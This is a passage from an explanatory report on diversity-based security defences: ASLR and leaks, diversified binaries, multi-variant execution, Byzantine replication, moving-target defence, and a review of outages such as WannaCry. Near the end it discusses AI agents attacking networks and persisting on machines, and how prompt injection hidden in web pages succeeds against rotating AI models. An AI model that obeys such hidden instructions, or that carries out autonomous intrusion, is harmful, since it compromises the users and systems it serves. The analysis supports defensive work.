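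Leaks often come from a second flaw, such as one that makes a program print parts of its own memory. Shacham and colleagues mentioned a 2002 article that used such a flaw to defeat PaX. In recent tests reported in *HAVE*, the full set of protections blocked the stack-overflow exploit in every trial, but an exploit that first leaked an address still succeeded in about a third of trials. Randomization increased the time that exploit took from 9 milliseconds to 71.

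A leaked address from one region of memory can also help an attacker find another. Linux places a program's heap a short random distance after its code, and Binosi and colleagues found that this distance had only 13 bits of entropy. An attacker who learns an address in the heap therefore needs about 8,000 attempts to locate the code, instead of 467 million. At 300 attempts a second, that takes under half a minute.

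Randomizing more bits of an address doesn't protect against leaks, because a leaked address reveals 40 random bits as easily as 16. Defenders have tried to prevent leaks, limit what each one reveals, and make leaked addresses harder to use.

### A different binary for every user

A compiler can make a leak less useful by varying the block's contents as well as its position. Compilers already choose among many equivalent translations of a program, usually looking for the fastest. A diversifying compiler makes some of these choices at random. Larsen and colleagues list many ways to do this. For example, the compiler can replace adding a number with subtracting its negative. It can swap two instructions if neither depends on the other, and it can insert instructions that do nothing almost anywhere. It can also reorder larger blocks of code if it adjusts the jumps between them.

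If every customer downloads a different version of a program, attackers can no longer buy a copy and assume it matches the victim's. They have to find out which variant the victim runs, or where the code they want to reuse is located in it. The idea dates back to Cohen's proposal, but Larsen and colleagues thought it had only recently become practical, because customers now download software individually and cloud computing can provide the processing power to compile each copy.

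Extra instructions and a less efficient order slow the program down. In *Profile-guided Automated Software Diversity*, Homescu, Neisius and colleagues tried to reduce this slowdown by using records of how a program behaves when it runs. Maintenance may be the bigger obstacle. A crash report refers to addresses that apply only to one customer's copy, and a patch that replaces particular bytes fits only one variant. Security tools also can't detect tampering by comparing a file's checksum with a published value. Larsen and colleagues listed patching and error reporting among the unsolved problems, and software makers still generally ship the same file to everyone.

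OpenBSD gets some of the benefit of diversity by rearranging software on the user's machine. Since 2016 it has reassembled the standard C library from its component files in a random order at every startup. It began doing the same with the kernel, the core of the operating system, in 2017, and with its remote-login program in 2023. The project can still distribute identical components, but each machine gets its own arrangement, so a leaked address reveals less about where the rest of the code is.

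Even a unique binary gives little protection if an attacker can read it. Larsen and colleagues describe an attack that uses a leak to read a running program's code one page at a time, looks for reusable pieces, and builds an exploit for that copy on the spot. OpenBSD responded in late 2022 and early 2023 by making program code executable but not readable on several types of processor. It also erases some return addresses that functions leave behind in memory, and starts some processes afresh so that each has its own layout.

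Other defenses make a stolen or altered address harder to use. Some Arm processors can attach a short authentication code to an address and check it before use. *LIPPEN* (2026) reports that these codes are 11 to 15 bits long, compared with 19 to 28 bits of entropy for ordinary ASLR. An 11-bit code has only 2,048 possible values, so this defense also depends on limiting how often an attacker can guess. The paper proposes encrypting the whole address instead.

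### Secrets and crashes

All three techniques depend on a secret, whether an address, a scrambling sequence or the arrangement of a binary. Security experts distrust defenses that rely on hiding how a system works, but Forrest and colleagues answered that passwords and encryption keys are secrets too. The comparison is fair in that a defender can publish the method and still choose new random values for every copy. But a running program uses its memory addresses constantly and stores many of them where a flaw may expose them, which makes them harder to protect than a password. Running different variants side by side can detect some attacks without relying on a secret.

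Even when attackers don't learn the secret, a blocked takeover often crashes the server, and the hospital needs at least one working server to admit patients. All its randomized copies contain the same flaw, so an input that fails to take over any of them may still crash them all. In the formula for spare copies, randomization reduces the chance *q* that one attack captures all the servers, but not the chance that one attack crashes them all.

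Shacham and colleagues argued against shutting down a server under attack, citing an estimate that Amazon lost about $180,000 for every hour offline. Spengler thought an hour of downtime would cost less than the theft of 100,000 credit card numbers. Both could be right, depending on whether a business would lose more from an interruption or a theft.

### Removing the flaw instead

Programmers can avoid most of these memory errors by using a memory-safe language, such as Java or Rust. These languages normally stop a program from reading or writing outside the space set aside for a piece of data, through rules enforced by the compiler and checks made while the program runs. The Morris worm's 536-byte request would have failed such a check. This protection doesn't rely on keeping memory addresses secret, so it still works if an attacker learns one.

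Larsen and colleagues noted that the checks can considerably slow a program that handles many lists of data. As a compromise, Forrest and colleagues had suggested in 1997 that each copy of a program perform only a small random selection of the checks. An attack might then succeed on some copies but would set off a check on others. The greater difficulty today is rewriting the large body of existing software in C and C++, because these languages leave most such checks to the programmer.

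Memory-safe languages do not remove the other dangers of a monoculture. A failed check commonly stops the program, so one bad input can still halt every copy. Every copy also still shares any mistake in what the program is meant to do, like the one in sendmail.

The developer of PaX wrote in 2013 that ASLR "was always meant to be a temporary measure" and blamed its long use on the failure to deploy better defenses. Two years earlier he had defended it because it added almost no overhead, so nothing was lost when it failed. That still looks like a sound reason to keep it, even on machines with stronger protection. CHERI, for example, is a processor design that attaches limits to every address and blocks access outside them. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) examined hardware faults that flip a bit and corrupt one of these addresses. It recommends ASLR as a second barrier, because an attacker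 who gets past CHERI still has to find out where to send the program.

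## Can variants running side by side reveal an attack?

Randomization stops protecting a program once an attacker learns the secret behind it. *N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) proposed a design that doesn't rely on a secret. It runs two or more variants of one program at the same time on the same input, and a monitor compares their behavior and stops the system if they diverge. An automatic tool builds the variants so that no attack of a particular kind can succeed on all of them. The idea of running two differently arranged copies goes back at least to 1968, when Knowlton suggested it as a way to find programming errors. Researchers now usually call the technique multi-variant execution.

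### One address, two memories

Suppose a computer's memory has addresses from 0 to 1,999. Variant A of a program uses only 0 to 999, and variant B only 1,000 to 1,999. Whatever A keeps at address 300, B keeps at 1,300. Each variant has its own addresses built in, so both work normally.

An attacker finds a flaw like the one the Morris worm used, which lets them overwrite a return address. They want to send the processor to a function that runs commands, which is at address 300 in A and 1,300 in B. Both variants receive the same input, so the attacker has to choose one address, and none works on both. If they send 300, A jumps to the function, but B tries to use an address outside its own memory and the operating system halts it. Sending 1,300 works on B but crashes A.

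By the time B crashes, A may already be running the attacker's commands. The monitor therefore holds back any action that would affect the outside world, such as sending a reply or changing a file, until both variants have attempted the same action.

Cox and colleagues describe such variants as having disjoint exploitation sets, meaning that no input can compromise one variant without setting off an alarm in another. Knowing both memory layouts doesn't help an attacker, because no address belongs to both variants. The real design separates the variants by the first binary digit of each address, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Ordinary address randomization with one random bit would stop only half of all attempts.

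A second variation deals with injected code. The tool puts a tag in front of every instruction, with a different tag for each variant, and the system checks and removes the tags just before the instructions run. Injected code can carry the right tag for at most one variant. Running the variants on two kinds of processor would not give the same assurance, because the same code can sometimes run on both. The winner of a 1984 programming contest was a string of numbers that ran as a program on both the VAX and the PDP-11.

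### What the guarantee depends on

The argument needs two properties, normal equivalence and detection. Normal equivalence means that on ordinary inputs the variants stay in matching states, apart from their deliberate differences. In the example, subtracting 1,000 from every address in B should give exactly the state of A. Detection means that if the variants are in matching states and an input compromises one of them, the same input must put another into a state the monitor recognizes as an alarm.

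Detection depends on normal equivalence, which means that the variants stay in equivalent states while handling ordinary inputs. An attacker might first put the variants into different states, so that A will pass the next request to a flawed function while B will pass it to a harmless one. The attacker could then take over A with an input that B handles without crashing.

Normal equivalence can be proved by induction, by showing that the variants start in matching states and that every normal step keeps them matching. Cox and colleagues thought a full proof was unlikely to be feasible for real programs, and comparing the variants after every instruction would be far too slow. Their prototype compared them only at system calls, the points where a program asks the operating system to do something. The researchers relied on informal argument for the steps in between, so the guarantee is exact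 only for an ideal system.

The method also covers only attacks that need a complete address. If a flaw lets the attacker change just the last three digits, 300 can become 450 in A and 1,300 can become 1,450 in B, and both addresses are valid. An attack that spills data from one variable into its neighbor needs only the distance between them, which is the same in both variants. *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, by Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues, later extended the method to a class of attacks that corrupt data.

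Covering more kinds of attack generally requires more variants. For each kind, the system needs two variants that differ only in the property that exposes the attack, so *n* two-way variations require *n* + 1 variants.

### Tests and slowdown

Cox and colleagues first ran the variants on separate machines. They wrote a small server with a deliberate flaw, and an exploit they could tailor to either variant. When they attacked the pair, each version of the exploit crashed one variant, and the monitor withheld the output. Instruction tags also disrupted an attack on a known flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that was running with the Apache web server. These few tests show that the mechanism worked, but they add little to the logical argument.

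Running the variants on separate machines could cause false alarms when a time stamp or network address in a web page differed between them, and it raised the average response time from 0.2 to 2.9 milliseconds. The team then put both variants on one machine and modified the Linux kernel to perform each input or output operation once and give both variants the result. They measured Apache's performance with this second version.

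| Setup | Delay, light load | Delay, heavy load | Data served, heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Apache | 2.35 ms | 17.65 ms | 9.70 MB/s |
| Two variants, separate addresses | 2.77 ms | 34.20 ms | 5.06 MB/s |
| Two variants, tagged instructions | 3.02 ms | 48.30 ms | 3.55 MB/s |

A lightly loaded server spends most of its time waiting for the network or the disk, so running a second variant slows it only slightly. A busy server has to do all its computing twice, which roughly halves its capacity. The prototype also had to block some system calls, including the one a program uses to start another program. Programs that do several things at once could still raise false alarms, because the variants might do those things in different orders.

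### Different products side by side

Running two products from different makers side by side can also reveal an attack. *On-line Intrusion Protection by Detecting Attacks with Diversity* (Reynolds, Just and colleagues, 2003) describes HACQIT, a system that sent every request to both Microsoft's IIS and Apache and compared the status codes in their replies. When the Code Red worm arrived, IIS reported success as the worm took it over, while Apache rejected the request as malformed. HACQIT treated the server that reported success as compromised, took it offline and kept running on the other. It then replayed recent requests against an exact copy of the failed server to find the one responsible, so that it could block that request and simple variations of it.

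Comparing different products can expose mistakes in what a program is meant to do, which variants of one program all share. But different products also disagree for harmless reasons. If one server followed the web standard correctly and the other did not, HACQIT would take a healthy server offline and block the harmless request from then on. Reynolds and colleagues expected this to be rare because both products were mature. The method also needs a second product that does the same job, and nobody sells a second version of a company's custom software.

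Comparing status codes misses an attack that changes a page or file without changing the status code. Comparing whole replies is stricter, but an intruder who controls one server can make it send the same reply as the others. In *Anomaly Detection with Diagnosis in Diversified Systems using Information Flow Graphs* (2008), Majorczyk, Totel and colleagues therefore compared what three web servers did internally. For each request, they recorded which files, processes and network connections exchanged data on each machine, and scored the similarity of these patterns from 0 to 1. A score below a set threshold raised an alarm.

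When run on a week of real requests to a campus website, 105,228 in all, the system raised 140 alarms, or 20 a day, and all were false. In a separate test, the researchers planted four flaws in one server's copy of a web application and exploited each. The system caught an attack that slipped commands to the database, one that wrote a file and one that ran a program. It missed the fourth, which planted a script to run in other visitors' browsers.

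The two results come from different setups, so they do not show how well a single system would perform on both tests. The false-alarm test used a threshold of 0.7 on a site with fixed pages, while the attack test used 0.8 on a site that generated its pages. With a threshold of 0.7, the system would have caught only the attack that ran a program. Since each planted flaw existed on only one server, the attack test also could not show what happens when all three share a flaw. Separately written programs often share mistakes, and if all three servers made the same one, their responses would match and the system would have no difference to detect.

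Cox and colleagues suggested combining the approaches by running two Apache variants with separate addresses alongside IIS on Windows. The Apache pair would detect any attack that uses absolute addresses, and adding IIS might detect others.

### Replicas that outvote an intruder

The systems described so far mainly detect attacks. Byzantine fault tolerance is meant to keep a service correct while an attacker controls some of its machines. In a Byzantine fault, a component may do anything, including send false answers. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a method fast enough for real use. Several machines, called replicas, each keep a copy of the service. They agree on the order of incoming requests, carry them out and reply to the customer separately. If at most *f* replicas are faulty, the customer can trust any answer that *f* + 1 of them give, because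 at least one of those replicas is not faulty.

The service needs at least 3*f* + 1 replicas. Out of *n* replicas, *f* may never answer, so the service has to be able to proceed after hearing from *n* − *f*. But the silent ones may only be slow, in which case *f* of the replicas that did answer may be faulty. The sound answers, of which there are then *n* − 2*f*, must outnumber the *f* faulty ones:

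*n − 2f > f, so n > 3f*

Tolerating one faulty replica therefore takes four, and tolerating two takes seven.

All of this assumes that replicas fail independently. If more than *f* of them contain the same flaw, one exploit may give an attacker control of *f* + 1 replicas, enough to make the customer accept a false answer. Castro and Liskov said that each replica should run different service software and a different operating system, and have its own password and administrator. In their follow-up, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), they saw "little benefit" in replication when replicas' failures are strongly correlated.

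No product can run on more than *f* replicas, or a flaw in it could compromise more replicas than the service can tolerate. Three products can then cover at most 3*f* replicas, which is too few, so the service needs at least four products, however many replicas it has. This is stricter than the 50% cap that Geer and his co-authors proposed in 2003.

Even with four products, the benefit of diversity depends on how hard each product is to break. The four-platform example gave each product a 10% chance of being broken, and at that rate diversity only halves the chance of losing two or more replicas. If each product's chance is 1%, diversity cuts the chance of losing two or more from 1% to about 0.06%. Garcia and colleagues found several combinations of operating systems with few shared flaws, so operators can find reasonably different ones.

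Replication itself need not be slow. Castro and Liskov's replicated file system ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than ordinary file systems without replicas. But the version they tested could not run different service software on each replica, so these figures don't include any slowdown from diversity. Voting also doesn't keep data secret, because every replica holds the data and an intruder needs to break into only one.

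An attacker with enough time might also take over the replicas one after another. Castro and Liskov therefore periodically restarted each replica in a clean state, even if nothing seemed wrong with it. The service could then survive any number of break-ins over its lifetime, provided fewer than a third of the replicas were compromised within any one short period, which could be a few minutes.

Restarting a replica does not remove the flaw, so an attacker can use the same exploit again. Cox and colleagues cite a proposal by Schneider and Zhou to re-randomize the replicas periodically, so that an exploit built for one layout soon stops working. *n-m-Variant Systems* (2019) points out that an intruder may also alter the stored data that a server reads when it restarts, which compromises the clean copy at once. It proposes using diverse servers to keep malicious changes out of the storage.

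### Staying in service

To take over an N-variant system, an attacker has to compromise every variant with one input, but a crash in any variant stops them all. Cox and colleagues counted a shutdown as a successful defense. The monitor can restart the variants, but the attacker can send the same input again.

HACQIT had a similar weakness. In *Learning Unknown Attacks*, Just, Reynolds and colleagues conceded that an attacker with a few exploits for each web server could keep disabling servers faster than staff could clean them. They hoped that blocking variations of each attack would force attackers to keep finding new flaws.

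Most later systems still stop when their variants diverge. *I'll Be There for You! Perpetual Availability in the A^8 MVX System* (2024) presents what its developers believe is the first full-scale system that can both detect and survive an attack.

The monitor is also a single point of failure, because anyone who takes it over can make it ignore differences between the variants. In the 2006 prototype, it was part of the Linux kernel that both variants used, so a flaw in that kernel could defeat the defense. The tool that creates the variants has to be trustworthy too.

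The extra computing remains an obstacle because each full variant repeats the program's work. Engineers can reduce it by duplicating only the sensitive code, such as the part that checks passwords, but the rest of the program then goes unchecked. *Divide and Conquer* (Vinck, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) introduced a partial form of multi-variant execution.

Other recent work uses the technique to catch accidental faults. *Divergent Multi-Version Execution (DME)* (2026) runs copies of a program at separate memory addresses on small embedded chips, in as little as 8 kilobytes of memory. If the same corrupted address appears in every copy, it can be valid in only one of them, which reveals the fault.

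*Galapagos* (2024) had language models write variants of 30 functions and compared their results as the program ran. When a faulty compiler mistranslated the original function, the combined program crashed instead of silently giving a wrong answer. But compilers can also remove the differences between variants. Of 166 variants that differed as written, only 126 still differed after compilation.

Qin and Gu (2025) apply multi-variant execution to running AI models inside protected hardware. Their system, MVTEE, compares differently built variants at set checkpoints, assuming that a given defect or exploit will affect only one of them. That assumption is plausible for a bug in the software that runs the model, but not for a mistake the model learned in training, because variants built to behave identically will all repeat it.

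## Does continually changing a system keep attackers out?

Attackers usually study a target before breaking in, to find out which machines it has, what software they run and where the flaws are. Moving-target defense repeatedly changes those details in a running system so that what the attacker has learned goes out of date. If the changes come often enough, the attacker has to keep starting again. This defense can work with one copy of a program, whereas multi-variant execution repeats the program's work in every variant.

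The US government took up the idea in 2009. NITRD, the program that coordinates federal research on computing, sorted 238 proposals for improving computer security into five themes and held a summit on them that August. It described the moving-target theme as "attacks only work once if at all." NITRD's *Cybersecurity Game-Change Research & Development Recommendations* (2010) kept it as one of three themes and called for a trial on a research network within 18 months. Security experts usually advise against complexity because it adds risk, and NITRD acknowledged that researchers would have to show that the complexity of a moving target was a benefit. Slides from NIST, the US standards institute, list the moving target among the themes of the federal research plan of December 2011.

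### Addresses, platforms and replicas

*Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) divides the techniques for continually changing a system into shuffling, diversity and redundancy. Shuffling rearranges the system's settings, diversity replaces its software with different software that does the same job, and redundancy switches among spare copies.

Changing network addresses is a form of shuffling. Van Leeuwen, Stout and Urias, in *Empirical Assessment of Network-based Moving Target Defense Approaches*, describe a version in which the network's switches replace each machine's real address with a temporary one. A central controller regularly picks new random addresses and sends them to the switches. The previous addresses keep working briefly so that messages already in transit still arrive.

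A system called Talent protects a running application by moving it to a different platform. It pauses the application, saves its state in a platform-independent form, and resumes it on a machine with a different operating system or processor, where an exploit for the first platform may fail.

Self-Cleansing Intrusion Tolerance (SCIT) rotates a service among identical virtual machines (simulated computers) and restores each one to a clean state while it is offline. An intruder loses control at each switch but can use the same exploit again, as with Castro and Liskov's periodic restarts.

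### At most twice the work

The main limit on constant change is that it less than doubles the average number of guesses an attacker needs to find a secret, as *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011) shows. Suppose a defense hides one of *K* equally likely secrets, such as a memory address. If the secret stays fixed, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess and needs (*K* + 1)/2 guesses on average. If the defender picks a new secret after every guess, ruling out wrong guesses no longer helps, so each guess has a 1 in *K* chance of being right and the attacker needs *K* guesses on average. The second average is 2*K*/(*K* + 1) times the first, which is always less than double.

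An attacker is certain to find a fixed secret with *K* possible values within *K* guesses, but has only about a 63% chance of finding one that keeps changing. Still, constant change would have lengthened Shacham and colleagues' attack on a 32-bit web server only from an average of 216 seconds to about seven minutes. Adding one random bit to the address would also double the average time, without the need to keep changing it.

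The benefit is smaller still if the attacker will accept any of several targets. Suppose eight machines share 256 possible addresses. An attacker who tries the addresses in turn finds the first machine after 28.6 tries on average if the machines' addresses are fixed, and after 32 if they change after every try. Changing addresses would therefore do little against a worm like Slammer, which chose addresses at random, but it would make an attacker's existing list of targets out of date. Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer (2016) point out in *Moving Target Techniques* that even this protection fails if the attacker can look up a machine by name, as staff do, because the lookup returns the current address.

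Defenders can do better if the attacker's search is predictable. *LLM* (2026), whose title refers to a look-ahead method, not large language models, uses a neural network to predict which addresses a scanner will try next and moves machines to other addresses. In a simulated network with eight machines and 256 addresses, the scanner found fewer machines than under two earlier methods. When the scanner chose addresses purely at random, the new method did only about as well as one of the earlier methods.

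Some attacks, such as the Morris worm's use of sendmail's debugging option, don't depend on the secret. An attacker may also get the program to apply its secret transformation to malicious data. Evans and colleagues concluded that constant change gives no advantage in either case.

### Attacks that need several steps

Change helps much more when an attacker has to find a secret piece by piece. Evans and colleagues describe such an attack on instruction-set randomization, which scrambles a program's instructions. The attacker injects a two-byte instruction that jumps back to itself. If the attacker has guessed the scrambling correctly, the server hangs; otherwise, it usually crashes. The attacker can therefore work out the secret two bytes at a time instead of guessing it all at once.

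They modeled a four-byte secret that an attacker finds one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a fixed secret takes 514 guesses on average and never more than 1,024. If the secret changes, the attacker has to start again from the first byte. The chance of finding all four bytes within *m* guesses, for *m* up to 256, is

*P(m) = C(m, 4)/256⁴*

C(*m*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things out of *m*. The table uses this formula with 300 guesses a second, which Binosi and colleagues considered realistic.

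| How often the secret changes | Chance of success before the next change | Average time to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Certain | 2 seconds |
| Every 100 guesses | 1 in 1,100 | 6 minutes |
| Every 25 guesses | 1 in 340,000 | 8 hours |
| Every 4 guesses | 1 in 4.3 billion | 1.8 years |

Evans and colleagues thought changing the system every 50 or 100 guesses was too slow to be effective. But they had rescrambled a program every tenth of a second while slowing it by only 14%. If an attacker made 300 guesses a second, the program would change every 30 guesses, which would hold off the attacker for more than four hours on average.

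When a program leaks its secret, the defender has to change the secret before the attacker can use it. Attackers can build the exploit automatically, so the defender may have only as long as two network round trips take. Few services can change their secrets that often. A less demanding policy is to change the secret after every crash or suspicious request, though a careful attacker may be able to probe the system without triggering a change.

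Hiding a second detail can help more than repeatedly changing the first. Suppose a server hides both an address, with 24 random bits, and a scrambling sequence that an attacker can normally guess one byte at a time. If a mistake in either one crashes the server, the attacker can't test them separately and must first guess the address and one byte of the sequence together, which is 32 bits. That takes 256 times as long as guessing the address alone, whereas constantly changing the address would at most double the time.

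### Rotation and the weakest platform

Rotating platforms can make a system less safe. Okhravi, Riordan and Carter (2014), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Dynamic Platform Techniques as a Defensive Mechanism*, tested Talent with five operating systems and two real exploits. One exploit worked on Gentoo Linux, the other worked on Fedora and CentOS, and neither worked on Debian or FreeBSD. The application moved to another randomly chosen platform every 40 to 60 seconds. The attacker aimed to control, for some unbroken period, whichever platform was running the application. The researchers ran 300 trials of 15 minutes for each number of platforms.

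Using more platforms increased the attacker's success when the attacker needed between one and two minutes of control, but reduced it when the attacker needed more than two minutes. The researchers found this so surprising that they first suspected a mistake in the data.

The effect of rotation depends on how long the attacker needs to keep control. If a brief period is enough, the attacker succeeds as soon as the application runs on any vulnerable platform, so rotation creates a weakest-link system. If the attacker has to keep control through several moves, every platform along the way must be vulnerable, which makes it an all-must-fail system. With three vulnerable platforms out of five, the first has a 60% chance of being vulnerable. The application always moves to a different platform, so after a vulnerable one, the next has a 50% chance of being vulnerable, because two of the other four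 are. The chance that every platform in a sequence is vulnerable is therefore 30% for two platforms, 15% for three and 7.5% for four.

An attacker with an exploit for Windows can wait until the application moves to Windows. This matters most when the harm is quick and irreversible, such as crashing a satellite. If the operator picks one of the five platforms at random and stays on it, there is a 40% chance that neither exploit will ever work, whereas an application that keeps rotating will eventually reach a vulnerable platform.

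Using fewer platforms can therefore be safer. Suppose an attacker needs control for more than half of the total time. If the operator rotates evenly among all five platforms, the attacker is certain to succeed, because three of them are vulnerable. If the operator instead picks two at random and alternates between them, the attacker succeeds only if both are vulnerable, which has a 30% chance.

Restoring each idle platform to its original state made a larger difference than the number of platforms. When the researchers did this, the attacker could never keep control for more than 60 seconds, even when relaunching the exploit every 20 seconds on average. This defeats an attack that depends on lasting control. It is less effective against an attacker who copies some files each time they gain control, because the exploit still works whenever the application returns to a vulnerable platform.

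In *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, Anderson and Mitchell used a mathematical model and reached a similar conclusion, that some settings of a moving-target defense made the protected system less secure.

### Results from whole networks

*Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity* (Chen, Cam and Xu, 2021) found a very large difference between changing a system on a schedule and changing it in response to an attack. The study simulated 6,325 connected computers, each running an operating system and one or two applications. Each program came in ten versions, all of them flawed, and the attacker had exploits for half. The researchers measured how much longer the attacker took to compromise a third of these computers than a third of a uniform network, averaged over 500 runs.

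| Strategy | Extra time steps the attacker needed |
|---|---|
| Different versions, never changed | 10 |
| Half the programs changed every five steps | 10 |
| Programs changed when a detector raised an alarm | 412 |
| Scheduled changes combined with alarms | 269 |

Scheduled changes were no better than leaving the mixture alone, because they replaced sound programs with exploitable ones as well as exploitable programs with sound ones. They kept the damage below a third only if the defender changed half the programs every two steps, or 90% of them every five. Changing half of them every six steps or less often left more computers compromised than changing nothing. Scheduled changes did best only against an attacker with exploits for more than 70% of the flaws.

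The alarm-driven strategy's success is weaker evidence for diversity than it seems. The detector missed only 10% of compromises, and the attacker could not tamper with it. Replacing a compromised program also removed the intruder, and Chen and colleagues did not simulate a uniform network that detected compromised programs and reinstalled the same version. Their results therefore don't show how much of the gain came from switching versions.

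Van Leeuwen and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, used real software on an emulated company network to test a defense that keeps changing network addresses. They scripted an attack that went from scanning the network to stealing data, and ran it with and without the defense. Every step succeeded without the defense, while with it the scan failed but the exploit still worked on the machine it reached. The defense partly blocked the attack's later attempts to spread, receive commands and send out data.

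Much of that protection probably came from restricting which machines could communicate. The switches allowed only approved pairs to connect, and machines did not respond to unknown ones. A network with fixed addresses could apply the same restriction. The script also couldn't adapt to what happened, and the researchers acknowledged that a live attacker would have.

Farhad, Tahera and colleagues (2026) note in *MTD-Playground* that most earlier studies of changing network routes tested only one kind of attack. They emulated a small company network and tried three kinds of multi-stage attack on its database while changing the routes between machines every 10, 20 or 30 seconds. Changing the routes every 10 seconds cut the success rate to between 4% and 20%, depending on the attack, and lengthened attacks to between 160 and 311 seconds. An attacker who can keep trying without being caught may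 still get in. At a 4% success rate and about five minutes per attempt, success would take about two hours on average.

None of these three studies used human attackers who could change their plans, and none ran on a network in everyday use. The main success in the field is memory-layout randomization, which usually changes the layout only when a program or computer starts. Cho and colleagues describe a survey of security experts' opinions on the cost and effectiveness of 39 techniques. Randomizing memory layouts and instruction sets came out best and randomizing networks worst, but the survey did not measure attacks.

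### What constant change costs

The changes that give the most protection also interrupt normal work the most. Moving an application between platforms requires carrying over its open files, network connections and unfinished input, and the software that does this adds complexity. An application that moves too often may have little time left to do its job. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, keeping the damage below a third through scheduled changes required replacing 18% to 25% of all programs at every time step.

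Changing addresses in the Sandia test delayed users by only about 30 milliseconds, but it made more work for administrators. To let every machine reach every other, the switches would have needed 2*n*² rules for *n* machines, or two million for a network of 1,000. Van Leeuwen and colleagues reduced the number by letting workstations communicate with servers but not with one another. They also warned that such a defense could make network faults harder to trace and outages longer. For example, an administrator who finds an address in yesterday's log first has to work out which machine was using it at the time.

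Older equipment may not tolerate the changes. NITRD's 2010 recommendations listed this among the obstacles, along with the question of who is liable if the defense itself disrupts a service.

### Automated attackers and switching among AI models

AI systems that attack on their own shorten the time between learning about a target and exploiting it, so defenders have to change the system faster. These AI systems may also learn to predict the changes, which would then no longer protect the system. Help Net Security's *Moving target defense must keep cyber attackers guessing* describes a project at Sandia to find out how quickly machine learning could break a moving-target defense.

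Researchers have mostly tested AI attackers on systems that stay the same. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI attacker facing no defenders captured all six targets on a small test network and 20 of 30 on a larger one. According to *ZERO-APT* (2026), earlier tests used targets that did not detect or respond to attacks. The paper adds a language model that checks the target's system logs for an intrusion in progress.

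Rotation with cleaning defends best against attackers trying to keep a foothold, and AI attackers have had trouble doing that. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) gave AI agents 128 tasks that required them to install something lasting on a machine, with three attempts at each. Turning on ordinary security controls lowered their success rates by 13 to 30 percentage points, to between 5.5% and 13.3%. The agents often mistook a blocked action for an ordinary command error and failed to adapt. The controls were static, so the study did not directly test moving-target defense, but the results suggest that current agents cope badly when a system behaves unexpectedly.

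A defender could also send each request to an AI model chosen at random. The reasoning about rotating platforms suggests what to expect, but it doesn't replace a test. Suppose one model in four will obey a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. If the defender picks one model at random and keeps it, the attacker has a 25% chance of success, and repeating the instruction does not improve it. If the defender picks a model at random for every request, each attempt has a 25% chance, and an attacker who tries ten times has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

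Switching helps if the harm takes several steps and each step may go to a different model. If five randomly chosen models must all obey the attacker's instruction, the chance of success falls from 25% to about 0.1% per attempt. This works only if each model evaluates the instruction independently. A model that has obeyed it may pass on altered files or notes, and the next model may act on them even though it would have refused the original instruction.

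## What have the large failures since 2003 shown?

Each of the large computer failures since 2003 hit a small share of the world's machines, but several stopped hospitals, ports and airlines. In some of these failures, a different operating system would have protected the victims. In others, competing products failed together because they contained the same code or depended on the same supplier.

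| Failure | What the victims shared | Reach | Fix available beforehand? | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2008 | Windows | 5 to 13 million computers after a year | Yes, for four weeks | Nearly a million still infected after six years |
| Heartbleed, 2014 | OpenSSL, an encryption library | 24 to 55% of popular secure websites | No, it came with the announcement | Big sites patched in two days but many kept old keys |
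| WannaCry, May 2017 | Windows | Over 200,000 computers | Yes, for two months | A kill switch stopped it the same day |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Ukrainian tax software, then Windows | About 49,000 machines rebuilt at Maersk alone | For only one of its ways of spreading | Two months at Maersk |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | A network-management program | Up to 18,000 customers | No, the update was the attack | Months of searching for intruders |
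| Log4Shell, 2021 | Log4j, a logging library | Unknown, across many products | No, it came as attacks began | Expected to take a decade or more |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A security tool on Windows | About 8.5 million computers | No, the update was the fault | About ten days, largely by hand |
| Amazon and Cloudflare, 2025 | Cloud services | Thousands of companies | No | Hours |

### Windows worms after Blaster

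The Conficker worm exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched on 23 October 2008. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. Yet the highest estimate of infections at the worm's peak is 15 million computers, at most about 1.5% of the billion or so Windows machines in use. This gap supports Ranum's point that machines with the same operating system differ in ways that matter to an attacker.

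The worm's author found ways around some of those differences. A second version also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords, so it reached machines that the original could not. Defenders benefited from the worm's own uniformity. Every infected machine checked the same 250 internet addresses each day for instructions, and a group of companies and researchers registered or blocked those addresses first. When the author raised the number to 50,000 a day, the group blocked most of those too.

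The group called cleanup its biggest failure. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years later. Cleanup had apparently gone more slowly than the replacement of Windows XP, and national centers set up to help owners clean their machines had made no visible difference. People who used other systems suffered little, because Conficker kept its network traffic low to avoid notice and its author never launched the large attack that many expected.

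WannaCry was ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment. It spread on 12 May 2017 through another Windows flaw that already had a patch. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), England's health service had sent its hospitals urgent alerts in March and April to install the patch. Every infected organization in the service had unpatched or outdated Windows machines, and most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. Better firewall settings would also have kept WannaCry out.

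This supports GAO's view that prompt patching was the main remedy, but it also shows that the remedy is unreliable in practice. Before the attack, inspectors had checked security at 88 of England's 236 hospital trusts, and none had passed.

WannaCry locked 34 trusts out of their devices. Another 46 reported disruption but no infection, for example because they had shut down their email as a precaution. The health service canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The number might have been much higher, but every copy of the worm checked the same internet address and stopped locking machines if the address answered. A researcher activated the address that evening.

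### Rival products with the same part inside

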